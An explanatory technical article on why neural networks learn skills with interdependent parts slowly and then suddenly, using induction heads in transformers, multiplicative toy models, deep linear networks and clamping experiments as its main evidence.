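# How neural networks learn skills whose parts depend on one another

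## Skills whose parts cannot be learned one at a time

Neural networks learn some skills gradually and others almost all at once, after a long stretch of training in which the error hardly changes. One suspected cause of the sudden learning is that the network needs several mechanisms to perform the skill, and each helps little until the others work.

A small, much-studied example comes from language models, which read and predict text in tokens (words or pieces of words). If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text and A appears again, B is a good guess for the next token. For example, a text that has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" once will probably continue a second "Mrs" in the same way. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can make this prediction with two parts. The first part marks every token with the token before it, so B is marked "preceded by A". When A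 appears again, the second part finds the token with that mark and copies it into the prediction. Neither part improves the prediction on its own, because the second part needs the marks to find B, and the marks don't affect the prediction until the second part uses them.

### Loss, gradient descent and the plateau

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to lower the loss, which measures how bad its predictions are. When the network predicts tokens or labels, the loss is usually the average of −log p over many examples, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. −log p is 0 when the network is certain of the correct answer, log 2 (about 0.69) when it divides its probability evenly between two candidates that include the correct one, and log 5 (about 1.61) when it divides it evenly among five.

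Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes, for every weight w, the slope of the loss with respect to w, and moves w a little way downhill:

w ← w − η · ∂loss/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step, and the gradient is the list of all the slopes. Each slope describes what happens when one weight changes slightly and every other weight stays where it is, which is where the difficulty comes from. If two weights a and b change by small amounts δa and δb, the loss changes by roughly

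(∂loss/∂a) δa + (∂loss/∂b) δb + (∂²loss/∂a∂b) δa δb

plus terms in δa² and δb². A benefit that comes only from changing a and b together sits in the product term, and gradient descent uses only the two slopes.

When a weight has its own target, its error starts falling immediately. If the loss is ½(w* − w)², where w* is the right value, the slope is proportional to the remaining error, so the error shrinks by the same fraction at every step. It falls fast at first and then more slowly. When the output is a product of several weights, the slope for each weight has the other weights as factors, so the error can stay nearly flat before it falls.

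A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss hardly falls. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear example. The researchers trained a small transformer to label an image from two labelled examples. Each sequence showed two image–label pairs and then a third image from the same class as one of them. The researchers shuffled the five labels for every sequence, so memorizing a label for each class did not help. The loss settled at log 2, with accuracy near 50%, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five labels. The network had learned that the answer was one of the two labels shown, and it gave them about equal probability. Later the loss dropped suddenly to almost zero and accuracy reached 99.99%.

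A network can have learned part of a task even while its loss is flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025) report in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* that shallow transformers trained on algorithmic tasks often have an interpretable partial solution during the plateau. Why the plateau lasts so long is a separate question. Singh and colleagues suggest that the plateau they observed may reflect a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some direction still lowers the loss.

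### Two attention heads that need each other

A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added at that position as the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, and that result stays there unless a later layer removes it. Attention layers move information between positions, and the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) that alternate with them work on each position separately.

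An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the stream at each position. It scores the query at the current position against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It sums the values using those weights and writes the result into the stream at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the information comes from, and the values contain the information that is moved.

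The two parts of the "A B ... A" example are two heads in successive layers. Researchers call a set of parts that together carry out an identifiable computation a circuit, and these two heads form the induction circuit.

1. At the position of B, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to the A just before it and copies A's identity into B's stream.
2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer forms a query from A. The key at B's position now contains the copied A, so the two match.
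3. The value at B's position carries B itself. The induction head copies it to the second A's position, and B becomes more probable as the next token.

With a single attention layer, the key at B could depend only on B and its position, so it couldn't match a query for A. An earlier head must first copy information about A to B's position. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. Their one-layer models could learn fixed associations from the training data, such as "if X occurred earlier and the current token is Y, then Z is likely", but each association applies only to particular tokens. The induction circuit also works for tokens that have never appeared together before, including random ones.

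The circuit matters outside toy models, though the evidence is weaker for larger models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed early, at the same time as a small bump in the loss curve and a sharp improvement in the use of earlier context. They had causal evidence that the heads produce this improvement in small attention-only models, but mostly correlational evidence in large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off all the induction heads in pretrained language models and tested the models on synthetic sequences. The performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above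 chance, and switching off an equal number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. These results establish what the finished heads do in models of modest size, but not how they formed.

It is less certain that each head is useless without the other. Singh and colleagues write that "presumably" neither lowers the loss alone, which is a reasonable guess rather than a measurement. The claim is probably too strong for ordinary text. A head that looks one token back lets a model predict from the last two tokens instead of only the last one, which helps even if no induction head uses the result. Training on shuffled labels removes most of this benefit. The training data, as well as the network, therefore affects how much two parts depend on each other.

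### Mutual dependence and the partial signal

A component is a part of a network, such as a weight vector, an attention head or a layer, that does one job within a larger computation. A subskill is a task that one component or small circuit can do alone, such as a single lookup. A composite skill is a task that a network solves only when several subskills work together. Its compositional depth is the number of steps the network must apply, each to the output of the previous one.

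The number of parts in a skill can differ from its depth. A network needs all ten inputs to tell whether an even or odd number of ten particular switches is on, but it can add them up in one step. To name the capital of the country where an author was born, it has to find the country before it can look up the capital. The number of parts also depends on how finely we divide the skill. The induction circuit has two heads and a depth of two, but Singh and colleagues divide it into five computations.

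The partial signal is the gradient a component receives while its partners are still untrained. It can be exactly zero, weak, or strong. Components are mutually dependent when each one's partial signal is small or zero and grows as the others improve.

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, offers a case in which one can compute it. He boiled an induction circuit, together with the classifier that reads its output, down to three numbers: one for the attention of each layer and one for the classifier. The task is to pick the right one of L possible labels when N of them appear in the context. If all three numbers start at zero, the slope of the loss with respect to the classifier's number is

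−(L − N) / (L(2N + 1))

With Reddy's usual values, L = 32 and N = 8, the classifier's slope has a size of about 0.044. The classifier can gain something by itself because a random pick among the 8 labels in the context is right more often than a random pick among all 32. The slopes for the two attention numbers are exactly zero, since attention enters Reddy's formula only as a multiplier of the classifier's number. When L = N, every label is in the context, so a random pick from the context gains nothing. The classifier's slope is then also zero, and the starting point is a saddle.

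Reddy describes the circuit as three "nested logits" (a logit is a score that the network turns into a probability). "Nested" here means that the parts depend on one another. The term is unrelated to Nested Learning, a 2025 proposal from Google to treat a model as a set of nested optimization problems (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025, *Introducing Nested Learning*).

The gradient that one part receives can grow once other parts work. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified two-layer transformer that sees N item–label pairs and must give the label of one of the items. Untrained attention averages over the whole context, which includes the right label diluted by a factor of about N, so the output layer gets a gradient of order 1/N from the start. Once the output layer works, the head that matches items gets a gradient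 of order 1/N². Once both work, the previous-token attention gets what the paper describes as a very strong gradient, and it forms quickly.

How soon a component starts to learn depends on how strong a training signal it gets before the others are in place. Plain gradient descent never moves from a point where every slope is exactly zero. Real networks start from small random weights, slightly away from such a point, and the time they need depends on how fast a tiny signal amplifies itself. A weak signal does change its component, but if nothing else strengthens it, a gradient a hundred times smaller takes about a hundred times as long to produce the same change. A component with a strong partial signal starts learning almost immediately, even if the complete skill needs other components that develop later.

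Two questions about any composite skill are how the delay before a network learns it grows with the number of parts and the compositional depth, and what shortens that delay. A skill with twenty parts would be slow to learn if each extra part added a fixed delay, but might be out of reach if each one multiplied the delay. Possible ways to shorten the delay include easier examples early in training, training on the subskills alongside the full task, and supervision of the intermediate steps. All three are meant to give a component a useful gradient before the other components have been learned.

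### Other explanations of a sudden drop

A flat loss followed by a fall does not prove that learning each part depended on the others. Experimenters can test this by clamping, which means holding chosen activations at their correct values throughout training. If learning each part did depend on the others, a network given one part from the start should learn the rest sooner, and a network that lacks only one part should learn it with no plateau.

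A simpler solution may also delay or prevent learning. In Reddy's task, a network can store the label of each class in its weights and ignore the context. If this brings the loss close to zero before the induction circuit forms, little error remains to train the circuit, and it may form late or never. Making the data harder to memorize should then make the circuit form earlier. But a simpler solution can also help. In Reddy's three-number model, learning to guess among the labels shown in the context prepares the classifier for the circuit.

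Another possible cause of delay is a long search over input positions. An untrained head spreads its attention over the whole context, so the one position that matters contributes only a small share of the head's output, and that share shrinks as the context grows. This could delay even a skill with a single part. Gopalani and Hu identified the slow learning of attention patterns as a key bottleneck and found that intervening directly on attention changed the length of the plateau considerably. Varying the context length while keeping the number of parts fixed would reveal such an effect, but would not always separate it from the effect of dependence between parts. In the analysis by Muşat and colleagues, the gradient is of order 1/N² because the matching head's attention is diluted across the context and the head also relies on an earlier head whose output is itself diluted, so the two causes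 multiply.

Finally, the suddenness may come from how the skill is measured. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If accuracy per token climbs steadily from 50% to 90%, and errors are independent, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 35%, with most of the rise near the end. *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) cites, raises this general suspicion in its title. The objection is stronger for all-or-nothing scores than for the plateau that Singh and colleagues recorded, because they measured the loss, which reflects small changes in probability, and it still stayed near log 2 before it fell.

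## Why a product of parts learns slowly and then suddenly

The smallest model of mutual dependence has one number for each part, and its output is the product of those numbers. With K parts a₁, a₂, …, a_K and a target s, the loss is

½(s − a₁a₂⋯a_K)²

Gradient descent changes a₁ at the rate

(s − a₁a₂⋯a_K) · a₂a₃⋯a_K

which is the remaining error times the product of all the other parts. The same holds for every part, and the model is simple enough to show how long the resulting plateau lasts.

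### Waiting times

If the learning rate is small, training follows a nearly smooth curve, and one can measure time t as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Suppose that all the parts start at the same small value ε. They then stay equal, and each follows

da/dt = (s − a^K) · a^(K−1)

Early on, a^K is negligible next to s, so da/dt ≈ s · a^(K−1).

- With K = 1 the rate is about s from the first step, so there is no plateau.
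- With K = 2 each part grows exponentially, as ε·e^(st), and reaches 1 after (1/s)·ln(1/ε).
- With K ≥ 3 the growth rate itself increases. The quantity 1/a^(K−2) falls at the constant rate (K−2)s from its starting value of 1/ε^(K−2), so it runs out after about ε^−(K−2)/((K−2)s).

The table shows how long the parts take to reach 1 when s = 1. These times leave out the slowdown close to the target, which matters most in the first column.

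| Parts (K) | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 333 | 333,000 |

So each extra part multiplies the delay by a factor that approaches 1/ε as K grows. A skill with twenty parts that all start at 0.1 would need more than 10¹⁶ time units, which is too long to be practical. If all the parts started at 0.9, the skill would need about 0.3 time units.

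The same equation makes the learning sudden, because each part grows faster as the parts get larger. With three parts and ε = 0.1, the first doubling of each part takes 5 time units, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. The loss changes even less than the parts do early on, because it depends on their product. With five parts and the same ε, each part has roughly doubled after 300 of the 333 time units, but the product is still below 0.0005 and the loss has fallen by less than 0.1%. Almost the entire drop happens in the last tenth of the wait, although the parts grow throughout.

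### Changing the starting point

Holding one part at its final value turns the problem into one with K − 1 parts. At ε = 0.1, this cuts the wait from 333 to 50, and holding a second part cuts it to 9. The plateau disappears once only one part is left to learn. Singh and colleagues simulated a version with three vectors in place of three numbers. Holding one vector at its final value made learning faster but left a plateau, and holding two produced a smooth exponential curve. Clamping experiments on real transformers use the same logic.

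A part can help even if it isn't finished in advance. Even a weak signal for one part can greatly shorten learning if it doesn't depend on the other parts. For example, if one of five parts is slightly useful by itself, and this adds a constant 0.05 to its growth rate, it grows from 0.1 to about 1 in 18 time units. The remaining four parts then need about 50, so the total is under 70 instead of 333.

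Starting the parts at unequal values also changes how long the wait lasts. The square of each part changes at the same rate, 2(s − P)P, where P is the product of all the parts. The differences a_i² − a_j² therefore stay constant throughout training, and a part that starts ahead stays ahead. Take three parts that start at 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Their product is 0.001, the same as for three parts at 0.1, but multiplying by the largest part barely shrinks the gradients of the other two. These behave like a two-part problem and need about 3 time units instead of 9. For positive parts with a given starting product, learning is slowest when they start equal. If exactly one part is zero, it still receives a gradient, but if two are zero, every gradient contains a zero factor and no part changes.

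### Deep linear networks

One class of networks, deep linear networks, follows the product model exactly. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step between them. It can compute only what a single matrix can, but it learns differently. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes, each of which links one input pattern to one output pattern with a strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the starting weights keep the modes from interacting, each mode obeys the product equation, with one factor per weight matrix.

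For two matrices they obtained the whole curve. If u is the product of the two factors and u₀ its starting value, then, with time in the units used above,

u(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀)

This is an S-curve. With s = 1 and both factors starting at 0.1, u reaches half its final value at t ≈ 2.3, which matches the estimate in the table. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the wait is inversely proportional to s, so a network learns strong correlations before weaker ones, each with its own rise. In simulations, the formula also came close to the learning curves of linear networks with small random starting weights and of a small nonlinear network on the same task. Saxe and colleagues warn that the agreement with the nonlinear network probably depends on the problem.

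Adding layers does little to slow learning if the product starts at the same value at every depth, but slows it severely if each factor starts at a fixed small value. They trained linear networks with between 3 and 100 layers of neurons on images of handwritten digits, using the best learning rate for each depth, and the number of training steps levelled off as the depth increased. This result is compatible with the table because they started the product at 0.001 at every depth, so each factor started closer to 1 in the deeper networks: at about 0.03 with two weight matrices and at about 0.93 with 99.

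Ordinary random weights can fail to meet the condition even if their average scale is right. Saxe and colleagues found that learning time grew with depth when they started from Gaussian weights of the usual size. Such matrices preserve a vector's length on average, but a product of many of them shrinks most directions nearly to nothing and stretches a few. When they started from random orthogonal matrices, which preserve every vector's length, learning time did not grow with depth.

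### Parts that must find a direction

A real component is usually a vector or a matrix, so it has to acquire a direction as well as a size. The simplest example is a matrix of rank 1, whose entry in row i and column j is u_i·v_j for two vectors u and v. Suppose a network tries to match it with two learned vectors x and y, using half the sum of squared errors as its loss. Gradient descent then gives

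dx/dt = (v·y)u − |y|²x

and the same rule for y with the roles exchanged. The first term pulls x towards u, but only as strongly as y already overlaps with v. The second term shrinks x, whichever way it points.

In 100 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about a tenth of its length along any given direction. If x and y start out fairly long, the shrinking term dominates at first. The network's incorrect initial output fades, and the loss falls to roughly that of a network that outputs zero, without any progress on the target. Each vector shrinks exponentially only while the other's length stays fixed, so this early decay slows as both shrink. The loss then plateaus while the small components along u and v amplify each other, as in the two-part model. Once these components are large enough, the loss drops in an S-curve.

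A matrix of rank r is a sum of r such products, and the network can match it with r pairs of vectors. In 100 dimensions, r random vectors span a space that contains, on average, r% of any target vector's squared length, so a hundred vectors capture all of it. A full-rank network therefore overlaps with every target direction at the start and gets a usable gradient immediately, while a low-rank network must first amplify a tiny overlap. A full-rank target also has many directions, which the network learns at different times, so the separate drops in loss blur into one gradual decline.

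Small simulations in 100 dimensions support the argument at the extremes. There was a clear plateau at rank 1 and none at rank 100, where the loss fell exponentially at first and then more slowly, as a power law. But the plateau at rank 10 was longer than at the lowest ranks, whereas the overlap argument predicts a shorter one. At full rank the loss curve is smooth even though every x still depends on its y, so a smooth curve is poor evidence that parts are independent.

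An attention head has four matrices, for its queries, keys, values and output. A simplified model leaves out the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights, so it describes four multiplied matrices more than attention. It uses an artificial loss that is low only if all four matrices are close to their targets. The gradient of each matrix then contains a factor that measures how well other matrices agree with their targets. That factor is close to zero at the start and may be negative, in which case it pushes the matrix away from its target. This need not prevent learning, because flipping the signs of two of the matrices leaves the head unchanged, and one of several equivalent solutions is usually nearby. In simulations at rank 2, the loss plateaus and then drops suddenly.

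Plateaus can also occur when squared error is replaced with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, though the details differ. In informal trials with cross-entropy, rank-2 targets produced two plateaus and rank-100 targets produced none, while at rank 10 training had trouble reaching the best solution. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, prolonged the early decay. These trials used few random starts, so they show that the pattern can persist under these changes but not how often it does.

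### From one saddle point to the next

When every part is zero, the product model is at a saddle point of the loss. With two parts, the loss curves downwards in some direction there, so small deviations in that direction grow exponentially. With three or more parts, the curvature is zero as well as the gradient, so the loss is much flatter near the saddle. This difference in curvature is why the wait is logarithmic in 1/ε for K = 2 and a power of 1/ε for K > 2.

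In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) found that linear networks with ordinary random weights of scale α have the same waiting times, of order ln(1/α) for two layers and α^−(L−2) for L layers. They proved that the network leaves the saddle at zero along a path on which it behaves as if every layer had a single neuron, and then comes close to a second saddle, where all its matrices have rank 1. For more than three layers, their proof guarantees this with probability at least one half. They conjecture that the network then visits saddles of rank 2, 3 and so on until it fits the data. When they trained a four-layer network to reproduce a matrix of rank 3, the loss had three plateaus.

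They also show that if the weights start large enough for the width of the network, training begins close to a perfect solution and far from any saddle, and the plateaus disappear as these networks get wider. If the weights start too small, a wider network takes longer to leave each saddle, but this slower training finds simpler solutions. In one test, the task was to reconstruct a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 1 from 20% of its entries. Small starting weights brought the error on the missing entries close to zero, while large ones left it about the same as, or worse than, that of a network that always outputs zero.

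Jacot and colleagues could only suggest that similar dynamics occur in nonlinear networks. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove a version for the first escape. Their networks use smooth activation functions such as tanh, and the first r layers start at a small scale ε while the others start at ordinary size. Up to constant factors, the escape time is

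- 1/Γ for r = 1,
- (1/Γ)·ln(1/ε) for r = 2,
- (1/Γ)·ε^−(r−2) for r ≥ 3,

where Γ measures how strongly the target correlates with the inputs. These are the waiting times of the product model, with r in place of K and Γ in place of s. The total depth affects only the constants. A network with fifty layers, of which two start small, has a logarithmic wait.

Rawal and DeWeese tested this for r from 1 to 6. For each r, they fitted one constant at a single initialization scale and used it to predict the escape times at the other scales. The predictions agreed closely with the measured times. They also held on two standard image datasets and under stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a sample of the data. However, the theory applies only when Γ is greater than zero. This is a serious restriction because two features of a target can cancel so that no linear correlation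 remains. Any escape then depends on higher-order terms and has a different timescale. Leap complexity is one way to classify such targets.

Their result also shows that a network can learn more than one feature in a single drop in the loss. If the network has a single output, several features of the target leave the first saddle together, because at that stage the network responds only to their combined correlation with the input. The separate rises that Saxe and colleagues describe come from networks with many outputs.

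### Where the model may mislead

The most obvious difference from a transformer is the residual connection, through which each layer adds its result to its input. In the product model, this replaces a factor a by 1 + b, where b starts near zero. For two layers the product is

(1 + b₁)(1 + b₂) = 1 + b₁ + b₂ + b₁b₂

and each b gets a gradient of ordinary size from its own term. If depth were the only source of the plateau, residual connections would remove it. For linear networks, *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) proves that training converges from a standard residual start, provided that the initial loss isn't too large. But if only the last term, b₁b₂, is useful for the task, the two parts are as dependent as before. That is roughly the situation of a previous-token head and an induction head on data with shuffled labels. K should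 therefore count the parts that have to work together and start near zero, which may be far fewer than the layers.

Residual networks can also run into a saddle later in training. *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks* (2019) describes six-layer linear networks that initially passed their input on almost unchanged and had to learn to flip its sign. Training drifted into a saddle region, and only two of five runs escaped within the allotted number of steps. A different initialization avoided the region. The same problem appears when each layer is a single number. The factors all start near 1 and must multiply to −1, and they shrink together towards zero, where the gradients vanish.

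Normalization layers, which rescale a network's activations to a standard size, should make small weights less of an obstacle, because a later layer no longer receives a weaker signal when an earlier layer's weights are small. But they don't turn a vector in the right direction. In a normalized network, ε is probably better read as the share of a component that already points the right way, which can be small even if the weights are large. This is an inference from the rank-1 case and would need testing.

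Adaptive optimizers change the waiting times more directly. Adam, for example, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, so a weight with tiny gradients can still take sizeable steps. In the extreme case where every part moves at a constant speed, the wait doesn't grow with K. The loss would still be flat and then steep, because the product stays small until the parts are nearly learned. When five parts are each halfway from 0.1 to 1, they are at 0.55, but their product is only 0.05. Adam shortens the wait less when gradients are noisy, because it scales up the noise along with the signal. In informal simulations of the matrix problem, Adam kept most of the pattern but brought back a plateau at full rank, where plain gradient descent had none. Perhaps it makes the network learn the different directions at more similar speeds, so that their drops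 coincide again.

Finally, a real network has many copies of each part. Suppose that the output is the sum of ten separate products, all with ε = 0.1. If each product has two parts, the copies share the work and the wait halves, from 2.3 time units to about 1.15. If each has five parts, the wait barely changes, from 333 to 332. But if the parts of one copy happen to start at 0.2, that copy needs only 41 time units and solves the task before the others have made much progress. A wide network with many heads is more likely to contain such a copy, so it can learn much sooner than a typical copy would alone. Singh and colleagues saw a milder effect of this kind when they allowed only one of the eight heads in the second layer of their transformer to work during training. Each head could learn the task alone, but the loss dropped at different times for different heads, and somewhat later than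 with all eight.

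## Induction heads: what experiments on their formation show

Researchers have tested the product model's predictions on the induction circuit by supplying some of its parts in advance.

A short sequence shows which parts there are. In A 0 B 1 A, the letters stand for images and the digits for their labels, and the correct next token is 0. Singh and colleagues divide the computation into five steps:

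1. A head in the first layer attends to the previous position: from 0 to A, and from 1 to B.
2. It copies what it finds into the stream at the current position. The stream at 0 now also contains A, and the stream at 1 also contains B.
3. A head in the second layer reads the right part of each stream. Its query has to come from the final A, its keys from the copied predecessors and its values from the labels.
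4. The head compares the query with the keys. The final A matches the key at 0, which contains A.
5. The head copies the value at that position, 0, to the output.

Step 3 is easy to overlook. A token and its copied predecessor are added together in one vector, so the second head has to pick out one and ignore the other.

### Building in the previous-token step

In-context learning is the benefit a model gets from earlier text without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. In models with at least two layers, this drop grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 as induction heads formed, between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. It then stayed at about that level. A drop of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

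Individual predictions changed as they would if the models had started copying earlier text. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at finishing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The coincidence in time is still weak evidence that the heads cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues point out that a model might learn at this moment to combine its layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. They therefore changed the architecture so that an induction head no longer needed an earlier head. In this "smeared key" design, each head replaces its key at position j with a blend of two neighbouring keys:

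new key = σ(α)·k_j + (1 − σ(α))·k_(j−1)

Each head learns its own number α, which σ maps to a value between 0 and 1. In A 0 B 1 A, the key at 0 can now include information about A without using another layer.

With smeared keys, one-layer models gained the in-context learning that they otherwise lacked, and deeper models gained it earlier. This would be expected if the parts of the circuit depend on one another. It is also evidence about how the circuit forms, which removing heads from a finished model can't provide. But the change made less difference in larger models, and it supplies only one part of the circuit. It may also help heads in other ways, since it lets any head respond to pairs of neighbouring tokens.

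### Clamping one part at a time

Singh and colleagues could supply the network with any of several parts by clamping that part's activations from the start of training. They used the image-labelling task described earlier, with handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, usually 50 characters with one image of each. A frozen, pretrained image network turned the images into vectors. The transformer had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. After training, it also worked on characters and pairs of labels it had never seen, so it had learned a general method. For the clamping experiments, the researchers concentrated on the second-layer head that learned fastest.

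The researchers clamped activations rather than installing finished weights, because two trained networks may store the same information along different directions of the residual stream. When they gave a new network the finished first layer of a trained one, it learned much faster if both had started from the same random weights. To supply the first layer's whole contribution by clamping, for instance, they computed the second layer's attention as if the sequence A 0 B 1 A were A A 0 B A, with each of the three middle tokens replaced by its predecessor, but still took the values from the original sequence.

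| Held correct | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five steps | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Steps 2–5 | Much the same |
| Steps 1 and 2 | Steps 3–5 | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | Steps 1 and 2, and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
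| Steps 1 and 2, and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| Steps 1 and 2, and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

It is unclear whether an iteration here means a weight update or a single training sequence, but the comparison between rows holds either way.

From these curves, Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact:

- **Layer 1** attends to the previous token and copies it forward (steps 1 and 2).
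- **Matching** reads the query and keys from the right places and compares them (step 4 and part of step 3).
- **Copying** reads the label and writes it to the output (step 5 and the rest of step 3).

The pattern resembles the three-vector toy model, in which the plateau disappears only when one vector is left to learn. Most earlier work concentrated on layer 1 and matching, and researchers often assumed that copying was easy. Copying is learned smoothly once the attention is right, but in the full network it has to develop alongside the other two parts.

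The dependence between parts is a matter of degree. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues fixed how one head split its attention between the right and wrong labels. With all the attention on the right label, the loss fell exponentially. As the split approached half and half, the loss fell more slowly, until it followed the usual plateau and drop. So a partly formed matching step can help copying develop, much as a partly grown factor does in the product model.

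### Harder data and spare heads

The three subcircuits also help to explain why some changes to the data delay the drop. Adding either image classes or labels delayed it. When Singh and colleagues clamped two subcircuits and trained the third, more classes slowed matching but not copying, presumably because the head must tell more images apart, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. With only layer 1 clamped, both changes slowed learning, so the separate causes could not be distinguished. More labels did not always slow the unclamped network, which learned 15 labels as quickly as 10 from some random starts. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they didn't test this.

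Extra heads sped up learning. All eight second-layer heads developed some induction behaviour. The strongest reached 98% accuracy alone, and the other seven together reached about the same without it. Removing any one of those seven made almost no difference, so removing heads one at a time would have wrongly suggested that most of them did nothing. The extra heads mattered more during training, when adding any one of them to the fastest head removed most of the delay seen with a single head.

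The first layer also contained redundant heads. Three attended to the previous token, and the strongest induction heads could use more than one of them. In the product model, the copy of a circuit with the largest starting values should come to dominate, but real networks seem less predictable. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a three-layer transformer with one head per layer, in which three different pairs of heads could form the circuit. The size of the starting weights alone did not determine which pair formed it.

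### Doubts about the three subcircuits

The main clamping results held for five random initializations, but they all come from one task and from networks small enough to train on a laptop in about seven minutes. The division into three parts also depends on what the experimenters chose to clamp.

None of the clamps left layer 1 as the only part to learn, so the claim that it would develop smoothly by itself is an inference from the other two subcircuits. The clamp on steps 1 and 2 also made step 3 easier, because it kept each token separate from its predecessor. This may account for some of the speed-up from 200,000 to 75,000 iterations.

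Copying in the trained network also relied on the first layer. When Singh and colleagues removed what the five other first-layer heads contributed to the second layer's values, accuracy fell to 34%. This reliance may explain why learning became very slow when they forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token, although forcing only some of them had little effect.

A network can solve the task in a different way. When one head's attention was fixed entirely on the wrong label, the loss again fell exponentially, because the network learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. The five steps describe the solution that gradient descent normally finds, and a clamp may lead it to a different one.

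These doubts are about where one subcircuit ends and the next begins. The finding that supplying some parts changes how the others develop doesn't depend on the exact boundaries.

### Tasks with useful partial solutions

On the image-labelling task, guessing between the two labels shown is the only partial solution visible in the loss. More of the partial solutions lower the loss on other tasks.

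Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, replaced copying with a task in which the network had to infer which of three rules applied. Each rule assigned labels to the same 64 items at random. Each sequence contained four items labelled under one rule, followed by a different item for the network to label. Because that item had not appeared earlier in the sequence, the network could not copy its label.

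A two-layer transformer with one head per layer learned this in three stages. Accuracy first levelled off at 30–40%, while the network relied only on memorized labels. It rose to about 75% when the network also used information about which labels appeared in the examples. It reached 100% when the first layer combined each item with its label, as a previous-token head does, and the second layer used the combined pairs.

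The middle stage works by elimination. Suppose that there are only two rules, and that the new item has label 3 under one and label 7 under the other. If no label repeats and 7 already belongs to one of the examples, the answer must be 3. With K items and K labels, four examples settle the question this way in a share 4/(K − 1) of cases. The network guesses in the rest, so its accuracy is

½ + 2/(K − 1)

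The formula gives 79% for K = 8 and 56% for K = 32, and Minegishi and colleagues measured accuracies close to its predictions. The shortcut helps less as K grows. In the task with three rules, the network skipped the middle stage when there were 128 or more items. With a single rule, accuracy rose in one step. The number of plateaus therefore depends on which partial solutions improve performance on the data, as well as on the final circuit.

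With two heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly. One head specialized in the solution that ignores the examples, while the other developed the full solution. The heads' attention patterns still changed abruptly, so accuracy can rise smoothly even when there are sudden changes inside a network.

### Timing in language models

Language models see far more varied data, but their induction heads form on a fairly regular schedule. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters and examined published models with up to 7 billion. If a batch contains B sequences of C tokens each, the heads start to form after roughly

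574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

updates of the weights. For sequences of 1,024 tokens, that is about 2,800 updates with a batch of 16 and 780 with a batch of 512. The larger batch needs fewer updates but about nine times as much text. The predicted and observed numbers of training tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This is less impressive than it sounds, because both numbers include the batch and sequence sizes, which varied enormously.

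Model size had no significant effect on when the heads formed, although the product model suggests that a larger network could gain much from having more copies of each part. On ordinary text, longer contexts made the heads form earlier, even though they give an untrained head more positions to search. Aoyama and colleagues attribute this to the larger amount of text in each update and the greater number of repeated word pairs.

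For induction heads to form, they must also improve the model's predictions enough. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text while varying how often a token returned and how often the same token followed it again. The second frequency mattered more than twice as much. If the earlier successor followed only 10% of the time, induction heads did not form however often tokens returned. *Patterning* (2026) reports a more direct intervention, in which giving extra weight to training tokens that fit the induction pattern made the heads form sooner, and suppressing those tokens almost entirely prevented them from forming. In the product model, both changes in weighting would correspond to changing s, the strength of what there is to learn.

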